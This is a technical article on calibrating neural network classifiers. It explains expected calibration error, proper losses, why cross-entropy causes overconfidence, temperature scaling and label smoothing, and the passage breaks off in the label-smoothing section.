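# Training-time calibration losses: label smoothing, Brier score and maximum mean calibration error compared with cross-entropy

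## What calibration is and why cross-entropy training produces overconfidence

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a news article, to one of a fixed set of classes. Most current classifiers are neural networks that output a probability for every class. The class with the highest probability is the prediction, and that probability is the model's confidence. Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy, so 80% of the predictions a calibrated model makes at confidence 0.8 are right. A model is overconfident when its confidence is higher than its accuracy, and underconfident when it is lower.

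Weather forecasters faced this problem long before machine learning, and one of the standard measures, the Brier score, comes from a 1950 paper on verifying forecasts. Deep learning researchers began studying it seriously after *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss et al., 2017) showed that the large image classifiers of the day were far more confident than they were accurate. The paper illustrates why calibration matters with two examples. A self-driving car should rely on its other sensors when the camera network is unsure, and a diagnostic system should pass doubtful cases to a doctor.

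There are two broad ways to reduce miscalibration. The first is to change the loss, the quantity that training minimises. Label smoothing softens the labels, the Brier loss applies squared error to the probabilities, and maximum mean calibration error (MMCE) adds a penalty for miscalibration. The second is to keep the standard loss, cross-entropy, and correct the probabilities after training. Comparing the two requires a way to measure calibration and an explanation of how cross-entropy affects a network.

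### Measuring calibration

A network for K classes ends in K raw scores, the logits z_1 to z_K, which can be any real numbers. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding the same constant to every logit leaves them unchanged. Logits of 4, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017, and the confidence is the largest of these, 0.936.

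Perfect calibration means that, for every value p, the probability of being right given a confidence of p is exactly p. Nobody can check that directly on a finite sample, because confidence varies continuously and hardly any two predictions share a value. The usual workaround is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions:

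ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |accuracy(b) − confidence(b)|

Take 1,000 predictions that fall into three bins:

| Confidence bin | Predictions | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 100 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 200 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 700 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.07 |

The ECE is 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.7 × 0.07 = 0.064, or 6.4%. A reliability diagram shows the same information by plotting accuracy against confidence, and a calibrated model follows the diagonal.

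Most papers on calibration report ECE, which has serious weaknesses. One is that its value depends on the bins. Merging the three bins above into one lowers the ECE to 0.054, although the predictions are unchanged, because the underconfidence in the lowest bin then cancels some of the overconfidence elsewhere. Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019) pointed out this cancellation in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*. Using more bins reduces it but leaves few predictions in each, which makes the estimates noisy. Nixon et al. also observed that networks put most of their predictions near 1, so one or two of the usual 10 to 20 bins largely determine the score. In their experiments, the ranking of recalibration methods changed drastically with the choice of calibration measure. Rankings were steadier as the number of bins varied when each bin held the same number of predictions.

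ECE also ignores every class except the predicted one. A model can be calibrated on its top prediction while its other probabilities are badly off, and a doctor, for example, may also care about the second most likely disease. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, distinguishes calibration of the top class from class-wise calibration, which checks each class's probabilities separately, and from full calibration of the whole probability vector. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Nixon and colleagues tested histogram binning, a correction that replaces each confidence with the accuracy of its bin. It cut ECE from 6.7% to 1.5%, but a version of the error computed class by class fell only from 22.4% to 18.1%.

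The third weakness is the most damaging for comparing methods. A classifier that ignores its input and always outputs the overall class frequencies can reach an ECE of zero, as *JUCAL* (2026) notes. Chidambaram and Ge (2024) demonstrated the problem in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, using a widely used vision transformer on ImageNet. They measured its accuracy on 10,000 held-out images, then used that accuracy as the confidence of every prediction on the other 40,000. ECE fell from 9.42% to 0.18%, and accuracy stayed at 85.14%. On those two measures, this method beat all three of the genuine correction methods they tried. But its confidences are useless for telling which predictions are more likely to be right, because a sharp photograph and a blurred one get the same value. Log loss worsened from 0.65 to 1.45 and the Brier score from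 0.227 to 0.275, partly because the method spreads the leftover probability evenly over the other 999 classes.

### Proper losses and their two parts

Cross-entropy, also called log loss, is minus the logarithm of the predicted probability of the correct class. The Brier score is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the one-hot label, a vector with 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. Both losses are strictly proper. A loss is proper if predicting the true probabilities minimizes its expected value, and strictly proper if no other prediction does equally well.

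The two-class Brier score shows why in one line. Suppose an event has true probability q and the model reports p. The expected squared error is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term on the right is zero only when p = q, and the second does not depend on p. Log loss splits the same way, into the Kullback-Leibler divergence of p from q (a measure of how much two distributions differ) and the entropy of q.

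If q is now the observed frequency among cases that received the same forecast, the averages of these two terms over a model's predictions are the calibration error and the refinement error. In *Rethinking Early Stopping*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) interpret refinement error as the loss that remains after the best possible recalibration. Calibration error is the loss that this recalibration would remove.

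If 70 of 100 predictions made at confidence 0.9 are right, the binary Brier score is 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25. Calibration error accounts for (0.9 − 0.7)² = 0.04 of this, and refinement error for 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The multi-class form sums over both classes, which doubles all three values. Log loss is −0.7 ln 0.9 − 0.3 ln 0.1, or about 0.765.

| Loss | Total | Calibration error | Refinement error |
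|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score (binary) | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Log loss | 0.765 | 0.154 | 0.611 |

Lowering every confidence from 0.9 to 0.7 removes the calibration error entirely. It leaves the refinement error unchanged, because the model still gives the same confidence to its 70 correct predictions and its 30 incorrect ones. Reducing the refinement error takes better discrimination. For example, the model might give 0.9 to 50 cases, of which it gets 45 right, and 0.5 to the other 50, of which it gets 25 right. It would still be right 70 times in all and still be calibrated, but its Brier score would fall to 0.17. ECE would be zero both for this model and for one that gave 0.7 to every case.

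### Why the cross-entropy gradient never stops

Networks trained with cross-entropy become overconfident even though the loss is strictly proper, meaning that its expected value is lowest only when the predicted probabilities are the true ones. Part of the reason is that this property concerns the average loss over labels drawn from the true probabilities, whereas a training set normally contains each image once, with one label. The loss on that single label is lowest when the network gives it a probability of 1.

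The gradient shows how training gets there. For an example whose correct class is y, the loss is

L = −log p_y = −z_y + log Σ_j exp(z_j)

Differentiating with respect to each logit gives

∂L/∂z_k = p_k − y_k

where y_k is 1 for the correct class and 0 otherwise. The gradient is simply prediction minus label. With the logits 4, 1 and 0, and the first class correct, it is −0.064, 0.047 and 0.017. Gradient descent moves against these values, raising the first logit and lowering the others, even though the prediction is already right. At a probability of 0.99 the upward push on the correct logit has shrunk to 0.01, and at 0.999 to 0.001. It reaches zero only at a probability of exactly 1, which no finite set of logits can produce.

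Once a network classifies every training example correctly, it can still lower cross-entropy by scaling up its logits. Doubling the weights and biases of the last layer doubles every logit, and so every gap between the correct class and the other classes. This lowers the loss on every training example without changing any prediction. *No Free Efficiency* (2026) makes the same point in terms of margins, the gaps Δ_j between the top logit and each of the others. Confidence equals 1 / (1 + Σ_j exp(−Δ_j)), so it rises with every margin, and if accuracy doesn't also rise, the calibration gap of an already overconfident bin widens.

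Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that gradient descent makes a linear classifier's weights grow without limit when some linear rule can classify the training data without error. No finite weights minimise the loss in that setting. The weight vector's direction converges to the one with the widest margin between the classes, while the vector's length grows like the logarithm of the number of steps. Training loss falls towards zero, but the loss on a held-out example on the wrong side of the boundary grows roughly in proportion to the length of the weights, so even one such example makes the validation loss climb indefinitely.

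The proof extends to deep networks only in restricted cases, such as training a single layer under certain conditions. But a convolutional network that Soudry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour images in ten classes, behaved much as the theory predicts:

| Epoch (pass through the data) | 50 | 200 | 2000 | 4000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm of last-layer weights | 13.6 | 19.6 | 25.9 | 27.5 |
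| Training error | 4% | 0.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Validation loss | 0.52 | 0.77 | 1.01 | 1.18 |
| Validation error | 12.4% | 11.1% | 8.92% | 8.9% |

Validation loss more than doubled while validation error fell by over a quarter. Soudry and colleagues concluded that one should keep training and ignore the rising loss, since the classifier is not getting worse. That is sound advice when only the predicted class matters, but the same table shows the predicted probabilities getting worse.

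This overconfidence does not show up on the training data. *Too Sharp, Too Sure* (2026) reports that under cross-entropy the ECE on the training set decays towards zero. This is expected, because a model that is always right and always almost certain is calibrated. On new images the model is still almost certain but makes mistakes, so its confidence exceeds its accuracy.

### What Guo and Mukhoti observed

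Guo and colleagues found the same split between loss and accuracy in much larger networks. They tracked test loss and test error while training a 110-layer ResNet, a convolutional network with shortcut connections between layers, on the 100-class CIFAR-100 dataset. Both dropped at epoch 250, when the learning rate fell by a factor of ten. The loss then rose again, while the error kept falling, from 29% to 27%. In their words, the network "learns better classification accuracy at the expense of well-modeled probabilities".

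Guo and colleagues then varied one design choice at a time. ECE grew substantially as they made networks deeper or wider. It was also higher with batch normalisation, a technique that rescales the signals between layers to speed up training. Increasing weight decay, a penalty on large weights, lowered ECE, even well past the setting that gave the best accuracy. This last result fits the weight-growth explanation especially well, though they said they could not claim causality.

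In *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020) trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 for 350 epochs, cutting the learning rate tenfold after epochs 150 and 250, and tracked correctly and incorrectly classified test images separately. After epoch 150 the average test loss rose markedly, and ECE rose with it. The whole increase in loss came from the misclassified images, while the loss on correctly classified images kept falling. The predicted distributions became more peaked for both groups during training. The network was therefore growing more confident even in its wrong predictions, which raised the loss on those images.

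Mukhoti and colleagues' plots of the training set show that the network had reached 100% training accuracy by epoch 300, but still shifted examples from lower confidence bins into the highest one between then and epoch 350. They also compared the weights of its last layer with those of networks trained on focal loss, a version of cross-entropy that counts an example less as the predicted probability of its correct class grows. The focal-loss networks started with larger weights, but between epochs 150 and 250, just as miscalibration set in, the cross-entropy network's weights became larger than theirs.

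In a smaller experiment, they fitted a logistic regression with two weights to synthetic data, once with cross-entropy and once with focal loss. Both models had the same decision regions, but the cross-entropy model had much larger weights and made nearly all of its mistakes with confidence above 90%. This is good evidence that a loss can change confidence without moving the decision boundary. It is weaker evidence of miscalibration, because they had flipped a tenth of the labels, and on such data even a perfectly calibrated model would make many of its errors with confidence near 90%.

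*Orthogonal Gradient Descent Improves Neural Calibration* (Hedges, 2025) tested an optimiser that targets this growth directly. The optimiser removes from each update the component along the current weights, which only rescales them. With a tenth of the CIFAR-10 labels, it matched the accuracy of ordinary stochastic gradient descent and gave lower test loss and less overconfidence, as one would expect if rescaling causes much of the problem.

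Memorising the training set under cross-entropy is probably not the only cause of overconfidence. Lane cites a proof that logistic regression is inherently overconfident even with plenty of data and few parameters, where memorisation cannot be the reason. He also cites evidence that a network's architecture matters more to calibration than its size, and that some recent designs, particularly those without convolutions, are among the best calibrated. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, still lists cross-entropy on one-hot labels as a cause. But the pattern reported in 2017, in which larger networks were more overconfident, no longer holds in general. Berta and colleagues note that models trained with a single pass over a very large dataset are often well calibrated. Overconfidence persists where training makes many passes over limited data, which includes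 most work on tabular data and the fine-tuning of large pre-trained models to a particular task.

### Temperature scaling

If overconfidence is largely a matter of the scale of the logits, rescaling them should correct much of it. Temperature scaling, the simplest form of post-hoc scaling and the one Guo and colleagues recommended, does this after training, with the network's weights fixed. The user runs the network on a held-out set of labelled examples, often the validation set, and stores the logits. The user then searches for the temperature T, the single positive number that gives the lowest cross-entropy on that set when every logit is divided by it. At test time, the model divides its logits by T before applying the softmax.

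With T = 2, the logits 4, 1 and 0 become 2, 0.5 and 0, and the probabilities change from 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017 to 0.736, 0.164 and 0.100. Dividing the logits by a positive number doesn't change their order, so the predicted class stays the same on every input, and so does accuracy. A T above 1 lowers confidence, and a T below 1 raises it. For the 100 two-class predictions at 0.9 with 70 right, the best T is about 2.6, which turns each 0.9 into 0.7 and removes the calibration error.

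Fitting T is easy. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows that the loss is convex in 1/T and has a single minimum as long as the held-out set contains at least one misclassified example. At that minimum, the model's average loss on the held-out labels equals the average loss expected under its own probabilities. An overconfident model starts with a higher loss than expected, and raising T closes the gap. If the model classifies every held-out example correctly, the fit fails because the loss keeps falling as T shrinks towards zero, just as the training loss kept falling as the weights grew. Mattei and Loureiro suggest ruling out any T below 1 as one safeguard for small held-out sets.

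Mattei and Loureiro also ask why cross-entropy can calibrate a network after training when it miscalibrated the same network during training. The usual explanation is the number of parameters being fitted. A network with millions of weights can become nearly certain of every training label, whereas recalibration fits a single number to both the correct and incorrect predictions on held-out data. They consider this explanation incomplete, since theoretical work on logistic regression has found that calibration does not simply worsen as parameters are added.

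The results that made the method popular date from 2017. Guo and colleagues reported these ECE values, with 15 bins, before and after scaling:

| Dataset | Network | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 4.60% | 0.83% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-110 | 16.53% | 1.26% |
| CIFAR-100 | LeNet-5 (a small, older design) | 4.85% | 2.02% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 5.48% | 1.86% |
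| 20 Newsgroups (text) | Deep averaging network | 8.02% | 4.11% |
| Reuters (text) | Deep averaging network | 0.85% | 0.91% |

The gain was largest where the initial error was largest, and there was none on Reuters, where the model was already close to calibrated. More flexible corrections did not do better on the image data. Matrix scaling, which applies a full linear transformation to the logits, overfitted the validation set and left the CIFAR-100 ResNet with an ECE of 25.49%, worse than with no correction. When Guo and colleagues fitted a separate factor for each class, the factors came out nearly equal, so the extra parameters made little difference.

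On Chidambaram and Ge's vision transformer, temperature scaling lowered ECE from 9.42% to 2.59%. Because ECE alone can mislead, it matters that two proper losses also fell: log loss from 0.65 to 0.57 and the Brier score from 0.227 to 0.220.

Temperature scaling can also correct underconfidence. *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction* (2026) describes two mildly underconfident networks that classify brain-tumour scans. Temperature scaling, with an average fitted temperature of 0.62, reduced ECE from about 6.6% to 2.0% for one network and from 7.2% to 1.6% for the other. A training loss modified only to lower confidence would presumably have made both networks' calibration worse.

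## The case for keeping cross-entropy and correcting the probabilities afterwards

If one number fitted after training can correct both overconfidence and underconfidence, there may be little reason to change the training loss. In *h-calibration*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2025) argue that a modified loss often lowers accuracy and requires retraining the model, which is expensive and awkward once the model is in use. They add that most such losses have no proven connection to any measure of calibration.

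Berta and colleagues offer a more principled argument, based on splitting a proper loss into calibration error and refinement error. A correction fitted on held-out data can remove calibration error after training, but not refinement error, so training should reduce refinement error.

### Training for refinement

Their main theorem holds for any proper loss and any number of classes. Write p for the model's output probabilities, y for the label and g for any function applied to the outputs:

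refinement error = min_g E[loss(g(p), y)]

calibration error = E[loss(p, y)] − min_g E[loss(g(p), y)]

The best g replaces each output with the true class frequencies among the inputs that received that output, as in the earlier example where every 0.9 became 0.7.

No correction g can reduce refinement error. If the network gives two photographs identical probabilities, their corrected probabilities will also be identical, so no correction can separate them. Temperature scaling doesn't increase refinement error either, because it never maps two different outputs to the same one.

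The theorem has a consequence for early stopping, the practice of keeping the network from whichever epoch had the lowest validation loss. That loss is the sum of the two errors, and if they reach their minima at different epochs, the lowest sum is a compromise. Berta and colleagues tracked both errors while training an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10. Calibration error reached its minimum first, and refinement error went on falling. (They had switched off weight decay for this plot to exaggerate the effect.)

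Computing refinement error exactly would mean searching over all possible functions g, which would overfit any finite validation set. The method searches over temperatures instead. After each epoch, it fits T on the validation set and records the validation loss after scaling. When training ends, it keeps the model from the epoch with the lowest recorded loss, along with that epoch's temperature. Fitting and scoring T on the same validation examples worked as well as five-fold cross-validation, perhaps because fitting a single parameter carries little risk of overfitting.

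They tested the rule on two networks and three image datasets, including SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. They trained each network ten times on each dataset, for 300 epochs, and held back a tenth of the training images for validation. Every result below was measured after temperature scaling, so the only difference between the models compared is the choice of epoch.

| Dataset | Network | Log loss, stopping on validation loss | Log loss, stopping on scaled loss | Accuracy, validation loss | Accuracy, scaled loss |
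|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 0.161 | 0.154 | 94.6% | 95.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet | 0.123 | 0.120 | 95.9% | 96.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 1.015 | 0.983 | 73.2% | 73.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet | 0.798 | 0.771 | 78.4% | 78.5% |
| SVHN | ResNet-18 | 0.120 | 0.119 | 96.9% | 97.0% |
| SVHN | WideResNet | 0.109 | 0.109 | 97.3% | 97.3% |

The gain on CIFAR-100 was about 3%, well outside the variation between runs. ECE also fell, from about 2% to 1.6%. On SVHN there was essentially no gain. On CIFAR-10, keeping the epoch with the best validation accuracy did almost as well, with log losses of 0.155 and 0.122, so most of the benefit there doesn't depend on estimating refinement error. On CIFAR-100, the same rule gave less than half of the gain.

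Berta and colleagues also tried the rule on tabular data, with boosted decision trees and two kinds of neural network. It lowered test log loss on most of the 65 datasets that had at least 10,000 samples. On smaller datasets the results were too noisy to favour either rule.

The image experiments compare stopping rules and use cross-entropy throughout, so they do not show whether another loss would reach a lower refinement error. The argument counts only against losses whose sole benefit is calibration that scaling would have provided anyway, not against a loss that helped the network discriminate between classes. Berta and his co-authors cite a 2021 paper by Wang, Feng and Zhang as evidence that changing the loss tends to bring only this kind of benefit.

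Berta and colleagues use a simple case to show how calibration error and refinement error can diverge. Two equally common classes form Gaussian clouds of the same shape, and a linear classifier separates them. The direction of the classifier's weight vector determines both the error rate and the refinement error, and its length determines the confidence. For any direction better than chance, exactly one length gives perfect calibration, and temperature scaling finds it. But training does not guarantee that the vector has the right length for its direction.

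They then analysed logistic regression with an L2 penalty (a penalty on the squared length of the weights) when there are many features and many examples. The penalty strength that minimises calibration error generally differs from the one that minimises refinement error. In one worked example, choosing the penalty by refinement and rescaling afterwards lowers log loss by 2%, and in the most favourable settings by up to 25%. Calibration error reaches its minimum first when most features are about equally informative, which matches what they saw with images. Refinement error reaches its minimum first when there are a few good features among many poor ones, so the advice is not always to train for longer.

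### When a proper loss calibrates by itself

Sometimes ordinary training produces a calibrated model and no correction is needed. In *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) show that, for any strictly proper loss, a two-class model is perfectly calibrated if and only if no function applied to its output lowers its expected loss. Real models never reach the true probabilities, but a model can meet this condition even when its loss is far above the best achievable.

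Since no real model is perfectly calibrated, they also proved a quantitative version. It considers only gentle corrections, which add an adjustment η(p) to the forecast p, where η changes no faster than p does and stays between −1 and 1. Two quantities matter:

S = max_η E[(y − p) η(p)]

G = E[(y − p)²] − min_η E[(y − p − η(p))²]

S is the smooth calibration error. It uses no bins, and unlike ECE it doesn't jump when forecasts move slightly. G is the post-processing gap, the largest cut in squared error that a gentle correction can achieve. The theorem is

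S² ≤ G ≤ 2S

Both bounds follow from expanding the square. A correction η reduces the loss by 2E[(y − p) η(p)] − E[η(p)²], which cannot exceed 2S. Multiplying the η that attains S by S gives a reduction of at least 2S² − S² = S². For the forecasts of 0.9 that come true 70% of the time, S is 0.2 and G is 0.04, which equals the lower bound. Similar inequalities hold for cross-entropy if the corrections apply to the logit instead of the probability.

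Minimising a proper loss does not guarantee a small gap, however, and Błasiok and colleagues give a counterexample with a single input x. The two classes are equally common, with class 0 spread evenly from −3 to 1 and class 1 from −1 to 3. The true probability of class 1 is 0 below −1, one half between −1 and 1, and 1 above 1. Logistic regression can only fit a smooth S-shaped curve to these steps, and the best curve passes through about 0.81 at x = 1. Class 1 therefore occurs half the time when the model predicts a probability of 0.75 for it, and every time when the model predicts 0.85.

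Temperature scaling cannot correct this model's probabilities because the logistic regression fit already has the best slope, so the fitted temperature is 1. A more flexible correction would help. Using temperature scaling to estimate refinement error therefore overestimates it, because the estimate includes some error that the more flexible correction could remove.

Deep networks may avoid the problem because a few extra layers can reproduce any gentle correction. If training has already made the easy reductions in loss, no such correction should remain. Błasiok and colleagues stress that this step is heuristic and that their theorems cover only two classes and the expected loss on the whole population. The difference between training loss and test loss also matters, because the image classifiers of 2017 memorised small datasets and so had made the easy reductions only in the training loss.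 A model that sees each example in a huge dataset only once is, in effect, being trained to reduce the test loss.

A small S also does not protect every user. Suppose a model gives 0.51 to events that never happen and 0.49 to events that always do, in equal numbers. S is only about 0.005, yet anyone who acts when the probability exceeds one half will be wrong every time. Swapping the two values would make them right every time. *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2026) proved that, for some proper losses, such failures exist however small S is. Adding a little random noise to the forecasts restores a weaker guarantee.

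### The L2-regularisation theorem

*L2-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error* (Fujisawa and Futami, October 2025) brought this line of work closer to ordinary practice. Its theorem covers models that minimise average squared error on n training examples plus λ‖f‖², where ‖f‖ measures the size of the fitted function f. If the optimiser comes within e of the objective's lowest possible value, smooth calibration error on the training set is at most √(λ + e). On new examples, the bound has two additional terms that shrink as n grows, one of which is larger for more flexible classes of function.

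The proof assumes that the class of functions contains every gently corrected version of its members and that ‖f‖ never exceeds 1. A correction can then raise the penalty by at most λ. If it cut the squared error by more than λ + e, the corrected function would score below the minimum, which is impossible. The post-processing gap is therefore at most λ + e, and S is at most its square root.

These conditions are demanding. Fujisawa and Futami checked them for kernel methods, which predict from weighted similarities to the training examples. The requirement on corrected functions holds for the Laplace kernel, a common similarity measure, only when there is a single input variable, and it fails for the Gaussian kernel even in that case. For the Gaussian kernel, and for the Laplace kernel with more than one input variable, they proved a bound that shrinks more slowly, as n^(−1/4) instead of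 n^(−1/2). They also proved versions for cross-entropy. The paper does not cover deep networks or more than two classes.

The guarantee is also loose. In the most favourable case, the Laplace kernel with one input, the bound for an exact minimiser is √λ + 30/√(nλ) plus a negligible term. With a million training examples, no choice of λ brings the bound below about 0.35, which is higher than the smooth calibration error of 0.2 for the model that predicts 0.9 and is right 70% of the time. The theorem is more useful for explaining what affects calibration. The model overfits if λ is too small and underfits if it is too large, and in the accompanying experiments with synthetic data, the calibration error of kernel ridge regression followed the predicted U-shape as λ increased. Guo and colleagues saw lower ECE with more weight decay, which is consistent with a moderate penalty helping.

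The one-input case is relevant here because a recalibration method for a two-class model takes only the model's score as input. Fujisawa and Futami tried kernel methods as recalibrators for small networks trained on two image datasets, and smooth calibration error fell steadily as they supplied more recalibration data. Their theorem is presented as a result about training, but it gives firmer support to correcting a model afterwards.

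### Pre-trained vision models

Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) provide the best-known evidence that newer models can do without a special loss. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, they measured 180 image classifiers from 16 families. Two designs without convolutions, the vision transformer and the MLP-Mixer, were more accurate and better calibrated on ImageNet than the networks of 2017, and they remained better calibrated after temperature scaling. CLIP, which was trained on images paired with text and not on ImageNet labels, was also well calibrated for its accuracy.

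Minderer and colleagues tested whether more pre-training data improves calibration, using BiT, a ResNet-based family. They pre-trained the same network on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images, then fine-tuned it on ImageNet. ECE after temperature scaling barely changed, at 1.85%, 1.82% and 1.85%, and they suspected that architecture was more important. The test is not decisive against the explanation from single-pass training, since fine-tuning could have erased an earlier difference.

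*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three older networks with three newer ones and found the newer ones underconfident on ImageNet. ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 9.4%, while an older vision transformer had an accuracy of 81.8% and an ECE of 3.8%. Temperature scaling reduced their ECEs to 1.6% and 2.1% respectively.

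So it is no longer safe to assume that recent pre-trained vision models are well calibrated without correction. If anything, the case for correcting them afterwards is stronger, since ConvNeXt, like the brain-scan networks described earlier, needed its confidence raised. But the underconfidence can't be attributed to cross-entropy alone, because Hekler and colleagues did not isolate its cause. The possible causes they list include heavy data augmentation and regularisation, as well as architecture and pre-training.

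Fine-tuning can undo good calibration, according to three papers from 2024 and 2025 cited by Berta and colleagues, two of them on language models. Hekler and colleagues add indirect evidence from fine-tuning ImageNet models on four medical imaging datasets. The newer networks were underconfident on ImageNet, so they became better calibrated as image corruption lowered their accuracy relative to their confidence. After these networks were fine-tuned on photographs of skin lesions, calibration error rose with classification error in every architecture. Hekler and colleagues concluded that the earlier behaviour came from training, not from the design of the networks.

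The ranking of architectures also changed. Convolutional networks were better calibrated than transformers on all four medical datasets, the reverse of what the 2021 results might suggest. Fine-tuning does not always produce overconfidence either, since the underconfident ConvNeXt had been fine-tuned on ImageNet. Anyone adapting a pre-trained model therefore has to measure its calibration on the new task.

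### The costs of correcting afterwards

Post-hoc scaling needs labelled examples that the model has not trained on, drawn from the same population it will face in use. Setting these aside leaves fewer examples for training, which matters when labels are scarce. The breast ultrasound dataset in the medical experiments, for example, has 780 images in total. Berta and colleagues acknowledge that their stopping rule can overfit small validation sets, and suggest cross-validation or a regularised correction to address this.

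On the medical data, Hekler and colleagues found that post-hoc methods helped about as much for skin lesions as for ordinary photographs, but less for breast ultrasound, chest X-rays and retinal scans. Scarce data cannot fully explain the difference, because the retinal dataset has more than 109,000 images. Temperature scaling was among the most reliable methods across the four datasets, although more flexible corrections had beaten it on ImageNet. The data used to fit a correction must also resemble the data the model is used on. A temperature fitted on clean ImageNet pictures made one network's calibration on severely corrupted ones worse than no correction.

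Huang and colleagues favour post-hoc correction but object to how people usually fit it. They argue that proper losses such as cross-entropy overfit and leave a calibration error that nobody can bound, and they propose a different objective. The worry is reasonable for corrections with many parameters, such as the matrix scaling that failed on CIFAR-100, but applies less to temperature scaling. Much of the evidence they cite also concerns training whole networks.

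A harder limit is that correcting the probabilities afterwards can miss errors that differ between groups of inputs. Suppose a diagnostic model gives a confidence of 0.8 to scans from two hospitals, in equal numbers, and is right 90% of the time at one and 70% at the other. Overall it is right 80% of the time, so its ECE is zero and temperature scaling has nothing to correct, but the model is underconfident at the first hospital and overconfident at the second. No other function of the outputs can fix both errors, because the outputs are the same at both hospitals.

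The decomposition counts this mistake as grouping loss, a component of refinement error. Here grouping loss makes up 0.01 of the binary Brier score of 0.16. A separate temperature for each hospital would remove this loss, but only if the user knows where each scan came from and has held-out labels from both hospitals. Otherwise the network has to learn to tell the two kinds of scan apart during training.

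## Label smoothing: training on softened labels

Label smoothing changes only the labels used in training. Szegedy and colleagues introduced it in 2016 to make an image classifier more accurate, and top-1 error on ImageNet fell from 23.1% to 22.8%. *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (Müller, Kornblith and Hinton, 2019) showed that it also affects calibration.

### The softened target

With K classes and a smoothing strength α between 0 and 1, the target for class k is

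t_k = (1 − α) y_k + α/K

where y_k is the one-hot label. With ten classes and α = 0.1, the correct class gets a target of 0.91 and each of the other nine gets 0.01. Müller and colleagues use this form, and so does *probly* (2026), a software library for uncertainty in machine learning. But Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation*, divide α among the K − 1 wrong classes only, which gives 0.90 and 0.011. The difference is negligible with 1,000 classes. With two classes it doubles the smoothing, because α = 0.1 then means a target of 0.95 in the first form and 0.90 in the second.

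The gradient is again prediction minus target:

∂L/∂z_k = p_k − t_k

For the earlier example with logits 4, 1 and 0 and the first class correct, α = 0.1 gives targets of 0.933, 0.033 and 0.033. The gradient is 0.003, 0.013 and −0.016, compared with −0.064, 0.047 and 0.017 under cross-entropy. Label smoothing slightly lowers the first logit, which cross-entropy would keep raising, because the predicted probability of 0.936 is already above the target. It also lowers the second logit and raises the third, because both wrong classes have the same target.

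Substituting the target into cross-entropy splits the loss into two parts:

L = (1 − α) × (−log p_y) + α × (−(1/K) Σ_k log p_k)

The first part is ordinary cross-entropy on the correct class y. The second is cross-entropy against the uniform distribution, which equals log K plus the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the prediction from uniform. This second part is lowest when every class gets probability 1/K, and it grows without limit as any probability approaches zero. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) derives the same loss in Bayesian terms, as a fit to the labels combined with a prior that favours evenly spread probabilities.

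### A finite logit gap

On a single training example, the smoothed loss is lowest when every predicted probability equals its target. The ratio of two softmax probabilities is the exponential of the difference between their logits, so at that point the correct logit exceeds each wrong one by

z_y − z_k = ln(t_y / t_k) = ln(1 + K(1 − α)/α)

With 10 classes and α = 0.1, the target gap between the correct class's logit and each of the others is ln 91, or about 4.5. At the same α, it rises to 6.8 for 100 classes and 9.1 for 1,000. As α approaches zero, the gap grows to infinity and the loss becomes ordinary cross-entropy. With smoothing, scaling up the logits beyond the target gap raises the loss. The minimum loss is also above zero. It equals the entropy of the target, which is about 0.50 for 10 classes and α = 0.1.

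*Cross Entropy versus Label Smoothing* (2024) derives a more general formula for an idealised network trained with a penalty on large weights. The gap is ln(K/(α + c) − K + 1), where c is proportional to the penalty's strength. Setting c to zero recovers the formula above. Since α and c appear only as a sum, the penalty affects the gap exactly as extra smoothing would, and even training with cross-entropy gives a finite gap when c is positive. This fits Guo and colleagues' observation that more weight decay lowered ECE.

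### The bias towards underconfidence

A finite gap prevents unlimited confidence, but it does not make the remaining confidence correct. Suppose an input belongs to class k with true probability η_k. Averaged over labels drawn from those probabilities, the smoothed target is

(1 − α) η_k + α/K

Cross-entropy is strictly proper, so the prediction with the lowest expected loss is this average target and not η_k. Label smoothing is therefore not a proper loss, as Horowitz and Gal (2026) point out in *Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration*. Given unlimited data, a sufficiently flexible network would learn the average target. *Regularization via Structural Label Smoothing* (2020) reaches the same target by showing that smoothing is equivalent, in expectation, to flipping some of the labels at random.

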